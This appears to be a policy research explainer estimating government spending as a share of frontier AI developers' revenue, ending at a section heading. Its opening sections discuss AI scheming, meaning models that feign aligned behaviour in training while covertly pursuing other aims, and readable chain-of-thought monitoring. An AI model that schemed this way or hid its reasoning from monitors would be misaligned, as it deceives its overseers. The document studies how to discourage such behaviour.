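# Government spending as a share of frontier AI developers' revenue

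## Why compare government purchases with AI developers' revenue?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell subscriptions to consumers, licences to businesses, and metered access through an API, which lets a customer's own software call the model. Governments are also customers. The government share is what governments pay a developer divided by that developer's total revenue over the same period.

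The ratio matters to people who work on AI safety because of one proposal. Under it, the United States and its allies would use their purchases to reward developers who, when training models, take more precautions against scheming by those models than the market would otherwise reward.

### Scheming, and what it might cost to train against it

A scheming model pretends to share its developers' aims while covertly pursuing others. Developers train a model by scoring what it does and adjusting it towards whatever scores well. If a model has picked up its own aims along the way and can tell that training will change it if it misbehaves, it has a reason to behave well for the time being. Its good behaviour in tests would then reveal little about what it would do with real access and nobody checking, and more training of the same sort might only reward the pretence. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the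 philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a subjective probability of about 25% that a somewhat better-than-human model, trained with baseline methods on long real-world tasks, would perform well in training in substantial part as a strategy for gaining power. His estimate doesn't cover scheming for other reasons.

A costly training practice is one that a developer adopts to make scheming less likely, even though it lowers capability, raises costs or delays release. Carlsmith suggests training on shorter tasks, which might leave a model worse at the long jobs that businesses want to delegate. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, want models to keep reasoning in written human language (the "chain of thought") so that people can read it and intervene, although models that reason in another form might perform comparably for less money. In its *FMF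 Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, advises against training the chain of thought to "look nice", which rules out an easy way of tidying it for customers who see it.

Readable reasoning belongs on the list because it makes covert plans easier to spot, and a developer can correct the ones it catches. It does not remove the motive for such plans. The Forum also qualifies its advice with "all else equal", and other conditions may not be equal.

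The capability penalty is the performance a developer loses, or the delay it incurs, by adopting a training practice that its rivals do not. When the practice is keeping a model's reasoning readable, Delaney and colleagues call the penalty a "monitorability tax", meaning the overall burden on the developer weighed against the benefit to society. The size of these penalties has to be measured by experiment, and it presumably differs a good deal from one practice to the next.

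The most important words in that definition are "relative to rivals", because if every developer accepted the same handicap, customers would have no better model to switch to. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a leading model is expensive to build (an estimated $40 million to train GPT-4) but cheap to serve (perhaps a few cents a query), so the leader can take on customers quickly and whoever comes second is at a significant disadvantage. A developer that accepted the handicap alone could therefore lose a large amount of revenue over a modest gap in quality. Delaney and colleagues describe this as a coordination problem in which everyone might be better off if developers kept their models readable, but each might still give up readability for fear of the others.

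### The proposal

A government could announce that it will buy frontier models only from developers who follow certain practices. A developer that adopts them would lose some commercial customers to less careful rivals, but would keep or win government business that those rivals forgo. If the government revenue at least matches the lost sales, a company that cares only about revenue has no reason to refuse. The break-even penalty is the largest commercial loss that the government's purchases would offset.

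The idea of steering suppliers through purchasing is old. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the US government often uses its buying power to enforce policies on its suppliers. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) gives private examples, including Walmart and Apple, whose purchasing rules shape their suppliers' labour conditions and environmental performance. For AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments write safety audits by outside experts into their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for fields such as health and defence. US law also seems to allow the government to set AI safety requirements through purchasing. A 2026 executive order made the federal evaluation of new frontier models voluntary, but the procurement-law scholar Tillipman (2026) argues in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is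 Your Customer* that the government can make it mandatory through federal procurement.

In most of these precedents, the supplier meets a standard at its own expense and gets the contract. A costly training practice is harder to require this way, because a developer usually trains a model once and sells it to everybody, so a condition on government purchases can weaken the product in every other market. The developer can also decline, and if the condition would cost more than the government contracts bring in, the sensible commercial choice is to give up those contracts and keep its other customers.

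Compliance with the condition also needs checking, and a buyer cannot tell from a finished model how its developer trained it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to have secure access to non-public material, including training processes and the insides of models. Of their four levels of audit assurance, they place the best current practice at the lowest and regard the top two as not yet feasible. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asks more narrowly for regular, externally verified reports on how far a model's architecture would let it reason without the reasoning appearing in its written text. A purchasing rule could plausibly require such reports today. Checking compliance with a rule about which tasks a developer used in training would take a deeper audit.

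Other policies could have a similar effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) compares several using a mathematical model of AI providers and the firms that build on them. In the model, audits and fines raise safety investment without extra public money but cut the profits from adopting AI, which might slow adoption. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, but the regulator has to fund them. Conditional purchasing resembles a subsidy that the government pays out of money it meant to spend anyway. However, an agency that insists on the practice also has to work with the weaker AI model, which a defence ministry may mind more than most buyers would.

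In the same model, the market might do some of this on its own. Firms harmed by unsafe AI models will pay more for safe ones, which gives the provider an incentive to invest in safety. But that incentive reflects only the harm that customers expect to suffer themselves, and much of the harm from a scheming model could fall on people who never bought it.

In an earlier article, *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Tillipman calls the American reliance on regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". She was writing days after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation shows that a government can use its position as a customer to punish a developer for reasons unrelated to scheming.

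### What the government share can and cannot settle

The share is the first number to find because it shows how much government purchases could influence a developer's decisions. Suppose that a practice drives away a tenth of a developer's commercial customers, and that governments account for a fiftieth of its sales. Government purchases at that level could not make up for the lost sales, however good the case for the practice. If governments accounted for half of its sales, the fear of losing them would dominate the developer's decision. The share is also comparatively easy to work out from contract records and company accounts, whereas estimating the loss of commercial customers requires experiments.

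Government's share of a developer's revenue can still mislead, because it reflects what the developer sells now, while rivals compete for the same contracts. Under a strict purchasing condition, non-compliant rivals' contracts would go to whoever complied, so a compliant developer might gain much more than its present government sales.

Profit margins have the opposite effect, because governments often buy at a discount. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, has arranged more than two years of discounted pricing for ChatGPT. If a service lists at $100 and costs $40 to run, a full-price sale leaves $60 towards the next model, while a half-price sale leaves $10. The developer would then need six half-price government sales to replace one lost commercial customer.

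Governments also affect developers' revenue through indirect demand, the purchases by contractors and other firms that follow what a government buys or forbids. A defence contractor that has to use approved models on government work may find it simpler to use them everywhere. Anthropic warned in its prospectus for a stock-market listing that government attitudes towards the company could affect its commercial customers and partners, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Companies routinely disclose that a policy change might hurt them, but Mint judged this warning broader than usual. The government share excludes indirect demand, so a small share could greatly understate governments' effect on developers' revenue.

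The government's share of revenue could give it less influence over developers if it buys separate models. OpenAI has offered the Defense Department custom models for national security "on a limited basis", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*. If a developer can apply the costly practice to the government's version alone, it can take the government's money and keep training its commercial models as before. Whether it can do so depends on the practice. A rule about the late stages of training might apply to only one version, but a rule about the underlying architecture would probably affect every model built on it, unless the developer paid to train a second model from scratch.

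### Measures that are easy to confuse

Both halves of the ratio come in several versions, and press reports often mix them.

Run rate is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. Booked revenue is what the company earned in a stated period. The two differ widely for a growing company. One that sells $1 million in January, $2 million in February and so on up to $12 million in December books $78 million for the year and ends it with a run rate of $144 million. Anthropic's run rate passed $65 billion in July 2026, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported*, while its booked revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Dividing a year's government purchases by a growing company's run rate therefore gives a share that is too small.

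Gross revenue includes the part of the price kept by cloud partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and net revenue leaves it out. *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who say that when a customer spends $1 on models through a partner, Anthropic counts the whole dollar and OpenAI counts only its own 20 cents. Partners' terms vary, so reducing Anthropic's cloud sales by the same four-fifths would be wrong. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) put the partners' share of Anthropic's 2025 marketplace sales at about 16 cents in the dollar, so a net figure would include roughly 84 cents.

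The choice of method can greatly change the headline figure. In October 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's run rate at $50 billion, and Mint attributed most of the $20 billion difference to an attempt to make OpenAI's figures comparable with Anthropic's. The same problem can arise with government spending. If an agency spends $100 million on OpenAI's models through a cloud company, and OpenAI books $20 million of it as revenue, then dividing the full $100 million by OpenAI's net revenue overstates that part of the share fivefold.

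Contract values need the most care. A contract ceiling is the most that may be spent under a contract, and an obligation is money that an agency has legally committed to pay. The US government's *Federal Spending Guide* (2023) defines an outlay as money that an agency has paid out. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists an agreement with OpenAI for prototype AI systems at a value of $200,000,000, with $1,999,998 obligated at the time of award. OpenAI described the $200 million as a ceiling. On 31 March 2026, the data company HigherGov, which republishes federal contract records, still showed $2.0 million obligated, so payments under the agreement could not have exceeded that sum by then.

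Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) compared the $200 million with OpenAI's claimed $10 billion of annual recurring revenue and arrived at 2 percent. Using the amount obligated instead gives 0.02 percent. Neither figure is the government's share of OpenAI's revenue, because the company had other government customers and the $10 billion is a run rate. The hundredfold gap comes entirely from the choice of numerator.

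Finally, a government's AI budget covers much more than the money that reaches model developers. It can include chips, data centres, software for weapons, research grants and consultants. The Department of War's list for that same day includes a $22.8 million contract with Echelon Services, a Virginia consultancy, for analytics and support work that includes using machine learning in contract administration. A search for AI contracts would pick up the full $22.8 million, though Echelon was to do all the work itself and nothing in the listing points to a purchase from a frontier developer. Such a search can also miss government money that does reach a developer. When a consultancy buys access to a model to build a system for an agency, the main award appears in the public database under the consultancy's name.

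## How much do frontier developers earn, and from which customers?

Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence of what a frontier developer earns, because the company had to publish them before it could list its shares. OpenAI filed its listing papers confidentially, so the public figures for its revenue come from people who have seen its investor presentations. Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, publish accounts but earn most of their money from businesses other than selling access to models.

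### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic earned $41 million in 2023, as Mint noted, then $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026), a company profile from an investor-research firm, gives 2026 revenue of $4.73 billion for the first quarter (more than in all of 2025), $11.56 billion for the second and $16.96 billion for the third, a nine-month total of $33.24 billion.

The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October covered results only to the end of June. The company added the third quarter a week later, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the new quarterly figures are unaudited. Anthropic also warned on the cover that the prospectus was incomplete and might change, and by 17 November it had filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration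 Statement* (2026). The annual figures are firmer because US rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The company added $5.4 billion in revenue, down from $6.8 billion the quarter before. Some of the slowdown came from price cuts, which Anthropic estimated reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to Sacra. Adding that back would raise growth to about 52%. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's models also lost ground to OpenAI's.

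Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October. The company booked about $35.3 billion in revenue in the twelve months to September, so a government share calculated from the run rate would be less than half the true figure.

### Anthropic's customers

Pay-per-use sales brought in $26.3 billion over the nine months, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion, according to Sacra. These categories don't match business and consumer revenue, because a company that buys Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for its staff typically pays for subscription seats as well as usage, and an individual programmer who calls the API pays by use.

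Account sizes give a better idea of how much consumers pay. Customers who each spent at least $100,000 over the past twelve months supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the other 26%, or roughly $230 each for the year. Very few individuals spend $100,000 a year on a chatbot, so consumers supply at most about a quarter of revenue, and probably less, because the smaller accounts include small firms.

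That fits what analysts believed before the accounts came out. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) put the enterprise share at about 80%.

Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers spending above $100,000 at the end of September, up from more than 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 spent at least $1 million, and around 250 spent at least $10 million. A government agency that paid Anthropic $10 million a year would therefore be among its roughly 250 largest customers but contribute about 0.03% of its revenue.

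Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers, which Anthropic did not name, supplied about 25% of its nine-month revenue. That is about $8.3 billion of $33.24 billion, or an average of nearly $1.7 billion each. According to Sacra, no customer exceeded 10% of revenue, so the largest paid at most about $3.3 billion. A government would have to spend on that scale for its departure to reduce Anthropic's revenue as much as losing one of its biggest private customers.

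The top five customers' share of revenue seems to be falling. Sacra reports that customers outside the top five generated 79% of third-quarter revenue, so the top five generated 21%. If the top five were the same companies throughout, their share in the first half of the year must have been about 29%.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are probably not among the five, although sales through their cloud platforms made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). If Anthropic counted these three resellers as customers, at least one would have accounted for 16% or more of first-half revenue, and it is unlikely that all three would have stayed under 10% over nine months. Anthropic therefore seems to count the companies that use the models as its customers, regardless of who bills them.

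Few of these customers have made long commitments. Sacra reports that Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to recognise at the end of September, which is less than it earned in the third quarter alone. Muppidi and Hirsch add that many customers could reduce or cancel their spending at any time. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Rolfes called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

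Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, recently shifted much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Its reason was competition, and Claude's quality may not have been a factor. Still, this suggests that a business can switch a large part of its spending between developers without much trouble, which a developer would have to take into account when considering a costly training practice.

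Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms. According to Mint, these probably include other AI developers who train their own models on Claude's answers. That share of the nine-month total would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, some of which Anthropic would lose if it enforced its terms more strictly, whatever governments do.

### What Anthropic keeps of each dollar

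All these totals are gross, so they include the fees that cloud partners keep. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's fees to channel partners, which include the three cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Subtracting that increase from the first-half revenue of $16.29 billion leaves about $13.6 billion, or 83% of it.

The $2.7 billion in fees is 35% of cloud sales in the first half of 2026, which came to about $7.8 billion. In 2025, according to Reuters, partners kept about 16% of marketplace sales. The cloud companies may be taking a larger cut, or the $2.7 billion may include substantial payments to other kinds of partner. In either case, the 83% is a better guide to Anthropic's net revenue in 2026 than anything based on the 2025 rate.

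Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying for the computing that customers used, compared with 12 cents a year earlier. Partner fees and marketing reduced the 85 cents to 66.

Low serving costs make discounted government contracts more valuable to a developer. At Anthropic's average cost of about $15 for each $100 of sales, a full-price sale leaves $85 and a half-price sale leaves $35, so about 2.4 half-price sales earn as much as one at full price. If the service cost $40 to run, it would take six. An agency that runs long automated tasks on a flat-rate plan could cost far more than the average to serve.

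### OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI told investors that its revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, which relied on one person familiar with the matter. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) repeats the figure and adds, from the same round of reports, that OpenAI's operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion while its adjusted operating margin improved from -150% to -109%.

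Those numbers are consistent. A loss of $10.9 billion at a margin of -109% implies revenue of $10 billion, and a loss of $10.1 billion at -150% implies about $6.7 billion for the second quarter, which makes the growth 49%. This makes a garbled figure less likely, but it isn't independent confirmation, because all the numbers seem to come from the same presentation.

Anthropic's filing is another reason to take such leaks fairly seriously. Before the company published its third-quarter results, Bloomberg reported revenue of $16.8 billion (quoted by thezvi), which was less than 1% too low. Bloomberg's adjusted operating margin was further off, at 11% compared with the 15% Sacra gives. Leaked revenue figures may be more reliable than leaked profit figures, but this is only one case.

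### Why OpenAI's run rate was both $70 billion and $50 billion

*OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (PYMNTS, 2026) recounts a 29 September Axios report, citing sources familiar with the matter, that OpenAI was on pace for annualised revenue of almost $70 billion. Mint attributed most of the gap between that figure and the later $50 billion to a change in accounting method. OpenAI has not published a reconciliation, but the quarterly figures allow a rough test of Mint's explanation.

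A September run rate of $50 billion, meaning twelve times the month's booked revenue, fits OpenAI's quarterly sales better than one of $70 billion. OpenAI averaged about $2.2 billion a month in the second quarter and booked $10 billion in the third. With a run rate of $50 billion, September brought in $4.2 billion and July and August averaged $2.9 billion, which is a steady climb. With a run rate of $70 billion, September would have brought in $5.8 billion and July and August would have averaged $2.1 billion, so monthly sales would have had to fall over the summer and then nearly triple in September.

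The size of the gap also fits. Axios's sources described the $70 billion as a 70% rise since the start of the quarter, so the run rate began near $41 billion. If it rose evenly, the quarter would have produced about $13.9 billion. OpenAI reported $10 billion, which is 72% of that, and $50 billion is 71% of $70 billion. The $70 billion therefore probably includes a good deal of money that customers pay for OpenAI's models but that OpenAI does not book as revenue. An unusually strong week, annualized, could also inflate a run rate, but it would produce the same ratio only by coincidence.

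Partner sales could be large enough to account for the $20 billion gap. If they account for all of it, and OpenAI books 20 cents of each dollar, as Albergotti's sources say, customers are spending about $25 billion a year through partners, of which OpenAI books $5 billion. Actual spending through partners is probably somewhat lower, because Mint attributed most, but not all, of the difference to the change of method.

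The same adjustment allows a fairer comparison of the two companies' third-quarter revenue. On a net basis, Anthropic earned about $14 billion, if it paid partners at the first-half rate, and OpenAI earned $10 billion. On a gross basis, Anthropic earned $17 billion and OpenAI about $14 billion. Anthropic leads by about 40% on the net measure and 20% on the gross one.

### OpenAI's customers

OpenAI has a much larger consumer business than Anthropic. It told investors that about 100 million customers, or 8.5% of weekly users, pay for ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by PYMNTS. It also sells advertising on ChatGPT, but it is unclear how much revenue this brings in.

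OpenAI's business sales are growing faster than its consumer sales. Axios's sources said business revenue had more than doubled since the start of the third quarter, while OpenAI added more consumer revenue in that quarter than in all of 2025. They did not separate business subscriptions from API sales, and there is no reliable public figure for either.

On the $70 billion basis, businesses plausibly now bring in over half of OpenAI's revenue. If business revenue exactly doubled to $35 billion, or half the total, it contributed $17.5 billion of the $29 billion increase. Annualized consumer revenue must then have grown by more than $11 billion, or nearly half, within three months. If it grew more slowly, businesses' share would be above half, unless business revenue grew by much more than 100%.

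On the $50 billion basis, it's much less clear that businesses bring in more than half of OpenAI's revenue. This basis leaves out $20 billion, most of it from businesses, because the customers who buy through cloud partners are overwhelmingly organisations. If businesses account for $35 billion of the $70 billion total, they could account for as little as $15 billion of the $50 billion, or 30%. To exceed half of the $50 billion, they would need to account for as much as $45 billion of the $70 billion.

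The number of subscribers gives a rough check. If subscribers brought in half of the $10 billion that OpenAI booked in the third quarter, each of the 100 million paying customers would have paid an average of about $17 a month. OpenAI sells a cheap plan called Go as well as more expensive ones, so the actual average could be higher or lower. Businesses probably bring in about half of OpenAI's booked revenue, and a claim that they bring in "over half" means little without the accounting basis.

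### Google, xAI and Meta

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports revenue by line of business, such as advertising, subscriptions and cloud computing, but gives no total for its Gemini models. Its cloud revenue is a poor substitute because Google Cloud also resells Claude and rents computing power to Anthropic. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion with Google's cloud, according to Rijo. Hindustan Times says that the commitment, then $114.5 billion, runs through 2033. Spread evenly, that is around $16 billion or more a year for Google, none of it from selling Gemini.

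Google also earns revenue from Gemini indirectly. Sacra notes that Google can build the model into Search, its office software, Android phones and the Chrome browser. The resulting revenue appears as advertising or software subscriptions. If Google adopted a training practice that made Gemini worse, it would lose some of this revenue too.

xAI's finances sit inside SpaceX. The AI company had already merged with the social network X, which sells advertising and subscriptions of its own, before SpaceX absorbed it. SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic under a deal that runs through 2029, according to Muppidi and Hirsch. A total for SpaceX's AI business could therefore combine sales of xAI's Grok models with advertising on X and rent from a rival developer.

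Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. It has released many of its models for free download and uses its AI mostly to improve its own apps and advertising, so its accounts contain no useful figure for model sales.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have revenue figures from which a meaningful government share can be calculated. For Alphabet, SpaceX and Meta, dividing government purchases by total revenue would not show how much the government contributes to their AI business. SpaceX's share would look large because of rockets and satellites, and Alphabet's and Meta's would look tiny because of advertising.

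| Developer | Period | Revenue | Customer mix | Basis | Quality of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.59 billion | Mostly businesses | Booked, gross | Company accounts, reported by Sacra |
| Anthropic | January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | 79% pay-per-use, 21% subscriptions; five customers about 25% | Booked, gross | Unaudited company accounts, reported by Sacra and Financial Express |
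| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Five largest customers 21% | Booked, gross | Unaudited company accounts, reported by Rijo |
| Anthropic | End of October 2026 | About $80 billion | No split | Run rate | Estimate by Sacra |
| OpenAI | Second quarter of 2026 | About $6.7 billion | No split | Booked, probably net | Calculated from the leaked loss and margin in PYMNTS |
| OpenAI | Third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | About 100 million paying ChatGPT customers; business share perhaps near half | Booked, probably net | One unnamed source, reported by The Information |
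| OpenAI | Late September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Business revenue more than doubled within the quarter | Run rate, probably gross | Unnamed sources of Axios, reported by PYMNTS |
| OpenAI | Reported in October 2026 | About $50 billion | No split | Run rate, probably net | Press reports; fits the quarterly figures |
| Google | 2026 | No separate figure | Consumers, businesses and advertisers | Alphabet reports by line of business | No usable figure for models |
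| xAI | 2026 | No separate figure | Grok users, possibly alongside X's advertisers and computing tenants | Part of SpaceX | No usable figure for models |
| Meta | 2026 | No separate figure | Almost entirely advertisers | Company total | No usable figure for models |

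## How much do governments spend on frontier models?

Government money reaches frontier developers by several routes, and only some of them leave public records that name the developer. An agency can sign an agreement with OpenAI, order ChatGPT under a government-wide discount, use a model through an existing cloud contract with Amazon or Microsoft, or hire a contractor whose software calls a model. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, and the Pentagon accounts for most of the visible spending.

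### The Pentagon's agreements with developers

The Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Each of the four agreements has a ceiling of $200 million, and Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) counted them as an $800 million investment. The Department of War announced one of the July awards under the name AIQ Phase LLC, so a search for "xAI" could miss it. AIQ Phase must be xAI's contracting company, since the other two July awards went to Google and Anthropic.

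The obligations on record are far smaller than the contract ceilings. At signing, the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 each to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If xAI received the same, the four obligations came to just under $8 million, or 1% of the combined ceiling.

OpenAI's agreement has the longest public record. According to HigherGov, the Pentagon later moved the agreement's end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised its potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. The official potential value therefore excludes the other $198 million, though the Pentagon could still add money through later amendments or a separate contract. HigherGov's entry for Anthropic's agreement also shows $2.0 million, but it was last updated in August 2025, so it would not reflect any later payments.

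The Intercept (2026) sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages on the four agreements, including later amendments, many of them heavily redacted. The amendments may well have added money. But three of the four initial obligations are known to be $2 million each, so the assumption that the Pentagon is spending $100 million a year with each developer requires evidence of spending about fifty times as high.

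The gap between ceiling and obligation also affects how much Anthropic lost when the Pentagon broke with it in February 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to integrate AI across the department. Fortune (2026) reported the loss of a $200 million contract. On the public record, Anthropic lost the chance of up to $198 million in future orders, and it's unclear how much of that the Pentagon would have ordered.

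In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson found that Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, had a little-reported $3.5 million contract with OpenAI for "AI platform training". He calls it the company's largest public payout from the federal government. It is 75% larger than the amount obligated under OpenAI's better-known $200 million agreement.

In 2026 the Pentagon made deals to use AI on its classified networks. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports one deal with OpenAI and another with xAI for the Grok chatbot. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reports that the Pentagon signed with seven companies on 1 May. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) names them as Amazon Web Services, Google,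 Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the startup Reflection AI.

Only three of the seven companies (Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) are among the main frontier developers. Nvidia's main business is chips, while Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud computing along with other companies' models. Even a published total for the seven deals would therefore overstate spending on frontier models. Permission to run a model on a classified network doesn't commit the government to spending any particular amount, although developers need it to sell there.

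### GenAI.mil and the Army's tokens

Most military staff who use a frontier model at work probably do so through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal portal. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, intending it for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By July 2026 the portal had 1.7 million users, according to a speech by the Pentagon's AI chief (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026.

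At OpenAI's list price of $15 a month for a government seat, 1.7 million users would cost the Pentagon about $306 million a year, and 3 million would cost $540 million. The Pentagon probably pays much less, because developers were offering civilian agencies similar products for a dollar or less when the portal opened, and the user count may include people who logged in once and never returned.

The Army provides better evidence of what happens when a government customer pays by usage. Its staff can use several language models in a workspace that the Army buys through Ask Sage, an intermediary between the military and the model developers. In June 2025, the Pentagon's AI office gave Ask Sage another $10 million to extend the workspace to combatant commands and senior Pentagon offices, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* (2025).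 Ask Sage keeps part of this money, and the developers share the rest.

Developers meter the use of their models in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Hale (2026) reported in *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* that troops had used up the Army's pool of tokens by mid-June 2026 and that the Army brought back limits. Demand was evidently much higher than the Army had planned for. It is less clear that this demand will turn into revenue, because a private firm whose engineers want more tokens can buy them if the work is worth it, whereas an agency needs money that Congress has already provided. The Army's funding after October was uncertain.

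### AI budgets and AI contracts

The largest headline figure for government AI spending is the Pentagon's AI budget for the 2026 fiscal year, which Dubach (2026) gives on his personal blog as $13.4 billion, up from $1.8 billion. Most of that is for drones. The department requested about $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft alone, plus money for uncrewed ships, submarines and ground vehicles. That leaves roughly a tenth for software of every kind, including the software that lets the drones work together. A frontier developer could win some of this work, but the total is a poor guide to government purchases of Claude or ChatGPT.

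Contract data is closer to what agencies have actually spent. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Brookings Institution, 2026), Denford, Dawson and Desouza counted 1,743 new federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. These contracts had $7.2 billion obligated and a potential value of $91.8 billion.

The $91.8 billion is a sum of ceilings, nearly thirteen times the $7.2 billion that agencies obligated over two and a half years. They obligated about $2.9 billion a year, or around 2% of the $140 billion that Fortune gives for annual federal technology spending.

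Very little of the $2.9 billion went directly to frontier developers. The four 2025 agreements account for about 0.1% of the $7.2 billion if the public record of their obligations is complete. Denford and colleagues found that large established vendors now dominate the market. The ones they had seen entering it in 2024 were the consultancies Booz Allen Hamilton and Accenture Federal Services and the data-analytics company Palantir. These firms pass some of what they receive on to model developers. Many of the contracts have no industry code yet, so the total can't be divided into software, hardware and staff.

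The figures also depend heavily on how the analyst searches. Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024*, from a firm that sells market research to contractors, identified $5.6 billion of obligations over three fiscal years, or $1.9 billion a year. For the shorter period from January 2022 to September 2023, Denford and colleagues found $675 million, or about $400 million a year. They counted only new contracts whose descriptions contained their search terms, which probably explains some of the gap. Because these two careful counts of the same market differ by a factor of nearly five, neither can establish the size of the much smaller market for frontier models.

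Still, the Brookings count is useful for estimating civilian agencies' spending. The Defense Department holds 98.9% of the potential value, which leaves about $1.1 billion for all other agencies over two and a half years. That is around $440 million a year for AI of all kinds, even if every contract reaches its ceiling. The Department of Health and Human Services came second with $138 million in potential value, and NASA had $45 million.

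### Civilian agencies and the $1 deals

For most of 2026, civilian agencies used the best-known frontier models at almost no cost. In August 2025, under OneGov, GSA's programme for negotiating on behalf of the whole federal government, OpenAI agreed to provide ChatGPT Enterprise to any participating agency for $1 for a year (GSA, 2025). Within a week, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government, also for $1 (GSA, 2025).

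According to the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *오픈AI, 美 정부기관에 AI 모델 50% 할인 공급키로*, rivals Google and xAI cut their prices even lower, to between 42 and 47 cents, and Microsoft provided its Copilot assistant free for a year.

By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, making them available to about 3.4 million people, according to a GSA official quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. If all these orders were at the promotional prices, the companies collected about $120 in total.

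The developers presumably expected to make money later. Tillipman, whose work FedScoop discusses, argues that a nominal price makes a purchase look exciting and low-risk, while the real costs come later, once staff depend on the product and the agency has lost bargaining power. Federal purchasing rules warn against entry pricing below cost for this reason. She thinks agencies depend on a product mostly out of habit and aren't technically tied to it. They could move to another chatbot, but employees would be reluctant because they would lose months of saved projects.

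The $1 deals ended on 30 September 2026. Google's terms required customers to renew at a price per user, according to FedScoop. GSA announced a new agreement with OpenAI in September, but FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reported that it had not yet announced renewals for Gemini or Claude at the time. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, had earlier told FedScoop that he expected vendors to base renewal prices on each agency's usage and the cost of serving it.

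GSA also runs USAi, a site where agencies can try models from several developers for free. It had 15 pilot agencies and a waiting list, according to Deltek's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*, and GSA planned to start charging agencies for it in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. Agencies would then pay GSA, so their payments wouldn't look like purchases from a developer.

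### OpenAI's terms from October 2026

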